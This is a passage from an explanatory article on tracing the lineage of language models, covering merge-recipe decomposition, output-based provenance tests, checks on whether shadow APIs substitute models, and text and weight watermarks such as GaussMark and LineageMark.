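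AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. Given Monarch and two decoys, modelDNA assigned a share of 1.000 to Monarch and correctly reported a single parent.

In all three checks, the list of candidates included the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool AlphaMonarch's grandparents but left out Monarch, it assigned 44% to one grandparent. The tool didn't classify the model as a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares might have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

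A missing parent can produce an even more plausible mistake. Suppose an investigator of Larch-Blend-7B knows about Larch-7B and Larch-Chat-7B but not Larch-Code-7B. If the chat and code task vectors are perpendicular, the fit gives 50% Larch-Chat-7B and 50% Larch-7B, which looks like a common way to soften a fine-tune. Only the large remaining error would indicate that the recipe is wrong.

A distance measure can help find candidates. When Ritch averaged the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which are about 0.29 apart, the merge was 0.143–0.146 from each. DARE merges with 90% of the changes deleted were much farther from their parents, at 0.77–0.81, so a search for close relatives could miss them. modelDNA also rejects merges that change the number of layers.

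### What a merge's record needs

A merge's record needs to list every parent, the merge method and the proportions, and a single "base model" entry leaves out most of this. If the entry for Larch-Blend-7B lists only Larch-7B, a search for descendants of Larch-Code-7B will miss the blend. If it lists only Larch-Code-7B, the record won't show that the blend could have inherited a flaw from the chat model.

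One number per parent isn't always enough to rebuild a merge. modelDNA's overall figures for NeuralPipe are 64% and 36%, but the shares vary by layer and by type of matrix, so those two figures can't reproduce the model. Rebuilding a DARE merge also requires the deletion rate and the random seed. For task arithmetic, the record has to include the base, whose share can be negative. For example, adding 1.5 times one task vector to the base gives the parent a share of 1.5 and the base a share of −0.5.

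Horwitz and colleagues found that popular merging programs usually write the parents into the model card. If these programs also added the complete settings, anyone could run a decomposition with the declared parents as candidates to check whether the stated proportions fit the weights. A large unexplained error could be a sign that the publisher left out a parent.

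## Identifying a model by its outputs or by a mark placed in advance

Suppose a start-up offers a model called `spruce-chat` only through an API, and Fernhill suspects that it descends from Larch-7B. Fernhill can't download the weights to compare them, but it can send prompts and study the answers. It could also have prepared for such a dispute by putting a watermark into Larch-7B before releasing it.

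### Comparing answers

Fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's habits in place, so a derived model often continues a sentence as its parent would. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this:

1. Collect random unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" is useless, because nearly every model continues with "be".
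2. Send them to the suspect, the possible parent and several control models, which have similar abilities but are certainly not the suspect's ancestors.
3. For the possible parent and each control, calculate the share of prompts on which its next token matches the suspect's.
4. Use a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions, to check whether the possible parent matches the suspect significantly more often than each control does.

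Say `spruce-chat` agrees with Larch-7B on 52% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 44%. The average of the two shares is 0.48, so

z = (0.52 − 0.44) / √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 1000) = 3.6

Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 tests. With only 100 prompts, z would be 1.1, which is unremarkable.

Each control adds another test, and the Holm–Bonferroni method adjusts for that. With three controls and a 5% limit, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. The method reports descent only if all three p-values meet their limits. If there are several possible parents, the software first finds the model most similar to the suspect, and reports no parent if that model is a control.

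Nikolić and colleagues tried this on 100 derived models with one to four billion weights and 383 smaller ones, all from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
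| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts found more relatives but also produced more false matches. Extra prompts make small similarities detectable, and some of these have causes other than descent. The 5% limit covers only gaps that arise by chance, so it does not prevent these errors.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones. Code models resemble each other, for example, so if the suspect is a code model and all the controls are general-purpose models, an unrelated code model can look like the suspect's parent.

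Nikolić and colleagues also reduced the number of prompts needed. For each prompt, they drew 64 candidates at random and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. About 500 prompts chosen this way worked as well as 3,000 random ones, although the selection weakens the test's statistical guarantee. Using fewer prompts can save considerable money, since a single query to OpenAI's o1 could cost more than $1.

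The test assumes that the suspect's developer isn't trying to defeat it. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that makes the same assumption. It needs the possible parent's scores for every next token, but only ordinary text from the suspect.

### A set of possible parents

Picking the most similar candidate isn't enough for a merge, which has several parents, or for a fine-tune of a fine-tune. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a method that returns a set of candidates:

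1. For each prompt, give a candidate a distance of 0 if its next token matches the suspect's and 1 if it doesn't. (A second version compares the meaning of the answers.)
2. Find the candidate whose average distance is furthest below the average for the whole pool, relative to how much it varies between prompts.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, and repeat step 2. Do this 1,000 times.
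4. Calculate the p-value, the share of shuffles in which some candidate stood out at least as much as the real one did. If it is at most α, usually 0.05, move the closest candidate into the provenance set and start again with the rest.
5. Stop when the p-value exceeds α.

If M* is the set of true parents, M̂ the set the method returns and N the number of prompts, the guarantee is

lim (N → ∞) Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

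With enough prompts, the chance of missing any true parent should be at most α. This requires that the prompts be independent and that two equally distant candidates not give the same result on every prompt. It also requires that no distance be extreme, which is always true here because distances range from 0 to 1.

The proof defines the true parents as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect, so its guarantee applies to descent only if the real parents are also the closest candidates. A grandparent is usually further away than a parent, so the proof doesn't cover it. The pool must also contain unrelated models. If it held only Larch-Chat-7B and Larch-Code-7B, and Larch-Blend-7B were equally close to both, neither would stand out and the method would probably return an empty set.

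The method worked well in practice, even for grandparents. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 455 public models with up to about three billion weights, taking the parents from the models' metadata. When 50 candidates included two real ancestors, the returned set contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 members. These tests used 100,000 prompts per model, which cost $22 to generate. With one ancestor, 15,000 prompts were enough to reach the guaranteed 95%.

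Qiu and colleagues also suggest using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score" for a developer accused of copying. The score averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and was close to zero when it contained one. But a high score shows only that no candidate in the pool stood out, so a developer who had copied Larch-7B could still get a high score if the pool didn't include Larch-7B.

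### What a match can mean

Two models can give similar answers without sharing any weights. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models that separate teams trained for the same task. Distillation is even harder to tell from inheritance. Larch-Mini-1B learned from Larch-7B's answers, so an output test may well link the two. Whether that is a false match again depends on whether distillation counts as descent. If two start-ups each trained a model on Larch-7B's answers, one model might even appear to descend from the other.

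The name a model gives when asked is weaker evidence, as the Rio 3.5 case showed. It is even weaker behind an API, because outsiders can't remove a hidden instruction that tells the model what to call itself.

### Whether an API serves the model it names

Customers of an API usually want to know only whether it gives them the model they are paying for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers.

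LLMmap identifies a model by sending it carefully designed questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. One study used it to test 24 endpoints at three popular unofficial services, or shadow APIs. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

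A low score alone could come from an unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim evidence of substitution only if the answers match a specific other model, and they don't treat even a match as proof. A service that passes could still switch models the next day. The researchers picked the three services partly for popularity, so the results don't show how common substitution is among the other 14.

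A provider may also replace the model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If the provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average difference from honest service is a tenth as large as with full substitution. A test that compares averages then needs about 100 times as many requests to detect the difference.

Honest providers can fail these tests as well. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that two providers may run the same model with different settings, so comparing an endpoint with a single reference copy can make a legitimate choice look like fraud. Its evaluation limits false alarms to 10% for every honest endpoint. That may be low enough for a customer choosing between providers, but not for a public accusation.

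*AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden instructions cause similar errors, making tests based on ordinary text wrongly flag honest providers. Its alternative is to give the model a task and a list of software tools, record which tool the model chooses over repeated trials, and compare the pattern with that of a trusted copy. This test distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the evaluation, which shows how well it detects substitutes but doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags honest providers.

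### Watermarks that show up in text

Fernhill could make Larch-7B easier to recognise by giving its text a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding token determine a quarter of the vocabulary, and the software makes the tokens in that quarter more likely. In a 200-token text, about 50 tokens should fall in their selected quarter by chance. If 80 do, almost five standard deviations more, a watermarked model very probably wrote the text.

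This works for a company that runs its own model. But people who download an open model control the software that picks the tokens and can switch the watermark off, so the publisher has to build it into the weights. One way is to train the model to imitate its own watermarked text. Another method, GaussMark, uses a secret key to generate small random numbers and adds them to some of the weights. To check a text, the publisher calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, and tests whether the changes correlate with the secret numbers.

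In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues built several such watermarks into Llama 2 7B and then modified the model as ordinary users do. The table shows how often they could still detect two of the watermarks at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts.

| Modification | Trained-in watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
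| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Adapter trained on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning aim to preserve a model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Full fine-tuning on general text trains the model to produce text without it. The merge is harsher on the watermark than most real merges, because people usually merge descendants of the published model, which would all start out with the watermark.

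Training the watermark in for longer helps it survive fine-tuning somewhat better. Gloaguen and colleagues trained it into a small GPT-2 model with about nine billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they could detect it in 84% of texts instead of 73%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, they could detect it in 91% instead of 66%.

People often modify a model more than once, for example by fine-tuning it and then quantizing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that no standard benchmark measures how well watermarks survive such combinations.

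A text watermark also can't prove that a model inherited weights, because a model can learn the watermark's pattern from watermarked text. For example, Larch-Mini-1B might learn it from Larch-7B's answers.

### LineageMark

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) puts marks in a model's weights and reads them from the weights, without generating any text. It is designed for chains of derived models in which each contributor adds a mark and can later check it without the original model or anyone else's key.

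A contributor's mark is a string of 32 bits. For each bit, the secret key selects a group of weights and gives each one a plus or minus sign. The software adds up the signed weights, and a positive sum stands for 1, a negative one for 0. Suppose the key selects the weights 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.04 with the signs +, −, − and +. The sum is

0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08

To store a 0 with a safety margin of 0.04, the software lowers the sum to −0.04 by shifting each weight by 0.03 in whichever direction reduces the sum. Real groups are much larger, so each weight moves far less. LineageMark changes only weights that are expected to stay stable, and stores every bit in several matrices. To read a bit, it regenerates the groups from the key and takes a vote across the matrices, giving larger sums more weight.

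Zhang, Xu and Zhu tested chains of three full fine-tunes on models from Meta's older OPT family, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The original developer and each of the three later contributors added a mark. All four marks could still be read with no wrong bits, as could 12 marks in a separate test. Two earlier watermarks did much worse in the same chains, with some marks falling to about 50% correct bits, the same as guessing. The four marks hardly affected the model's general abilities.

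In the largest model, the marks also survived 8-bit quantization, five kinds of adapter-style training and the random removal of 40% of the weights. After 4-bit quantization, at least 29 of each mark's 32 bits were still correct. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, 20 times the rate in the main tests, also left 29 correct bits.

These results look far better than those for text watermarks, but they come from smaller models and a different kind of mark. The tests also did not include merging. When two models are merged by plain averaging, each signed sum is the average of the parents' sums, so Fernhill's mark should survive in Larch-Blend-7B if both parents still carry it. If only Larch-Chat-7B's developer had added a mark, the mark's sums would be averaged with arbitrary sums from Larch-Code-7B, which could reverse some of its bits.

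Removing the mark deliberately may be easier than the tests suggest. The key selects weights by their position, so reordering the features inside each layer would probably make the mark unreadable without changing the model's answers.

Zhang, Xu and Zhu accept a claim if at least 75% of the bits match. They tried 50 wrong keys against each of the four marks, and one of the 200 attempts passed. This is consistent with chance, since random guessing gets at least 24 of 32 bits right about 0.35% of the time. That false-match rate is low enough for checking one model, but a hub that checked one key against 2.9 million unrelated models would get about 10,000 false matches. Requiring at least 30 correct bits would bring the expected number below one, but could miss copies quantized to 4 bits.

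An impostor could also run the mark reader on any finished model with their own key and claim the resulting 32 bits as their mark. To prevent this, contributors would have to record a digest of their key and bits in a public log before release. Revealing the key to prove a claim to a sceptic is also risky, because anyone who has the key can erase the mark.

### Access, cooperation and cost

| Method | What the investigator needs | Preparation before release | Main cost |
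|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | The suspect's answers, and access to candidates and unrelated models | None | Hundreds to 100,000 short prompts per model |
| Endpoint check | The endpoint's answers and a trusted copy of the named model | None | Queries, repeated over time |
| Text watermark in the weights | The suspect's text and the secret key | The publisher builds in the mark | Extra training or an edit to the weights |
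| LineageMark | The suspect's weights and a contributor's key | Each contributor adds a mark | About 13 minutes to mark a model with 1.3 billion weights |
| Weight comparison | The weights of both models | None | Minutes on an ordinary computer |

Fernhill could investigate `spruce-chat` with an output test today, but could use a watermark only if it had placed one in advance. For a downloadable model, comparing weights is usually the better choice because it needs no preparation and gives stronger evidence of inheritance. LineageMark would let an intermediate contributor show their part in a model after the earlier versions have disappeared, which a weight comparison can't do.

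A cooperative developer could in principle supply a cryptographic proof that training followed a stated process, but Casper and colleagues judge that this still takes too much computation for large models. They also read the documentation of 16 prominent open models, including the most downloaded 2025 releases from ten developers, and found no mention of watermarks or other provenance methods. Some of the developers may use such methods without reporting them, but outsiders can't check for a mark they don't know about.
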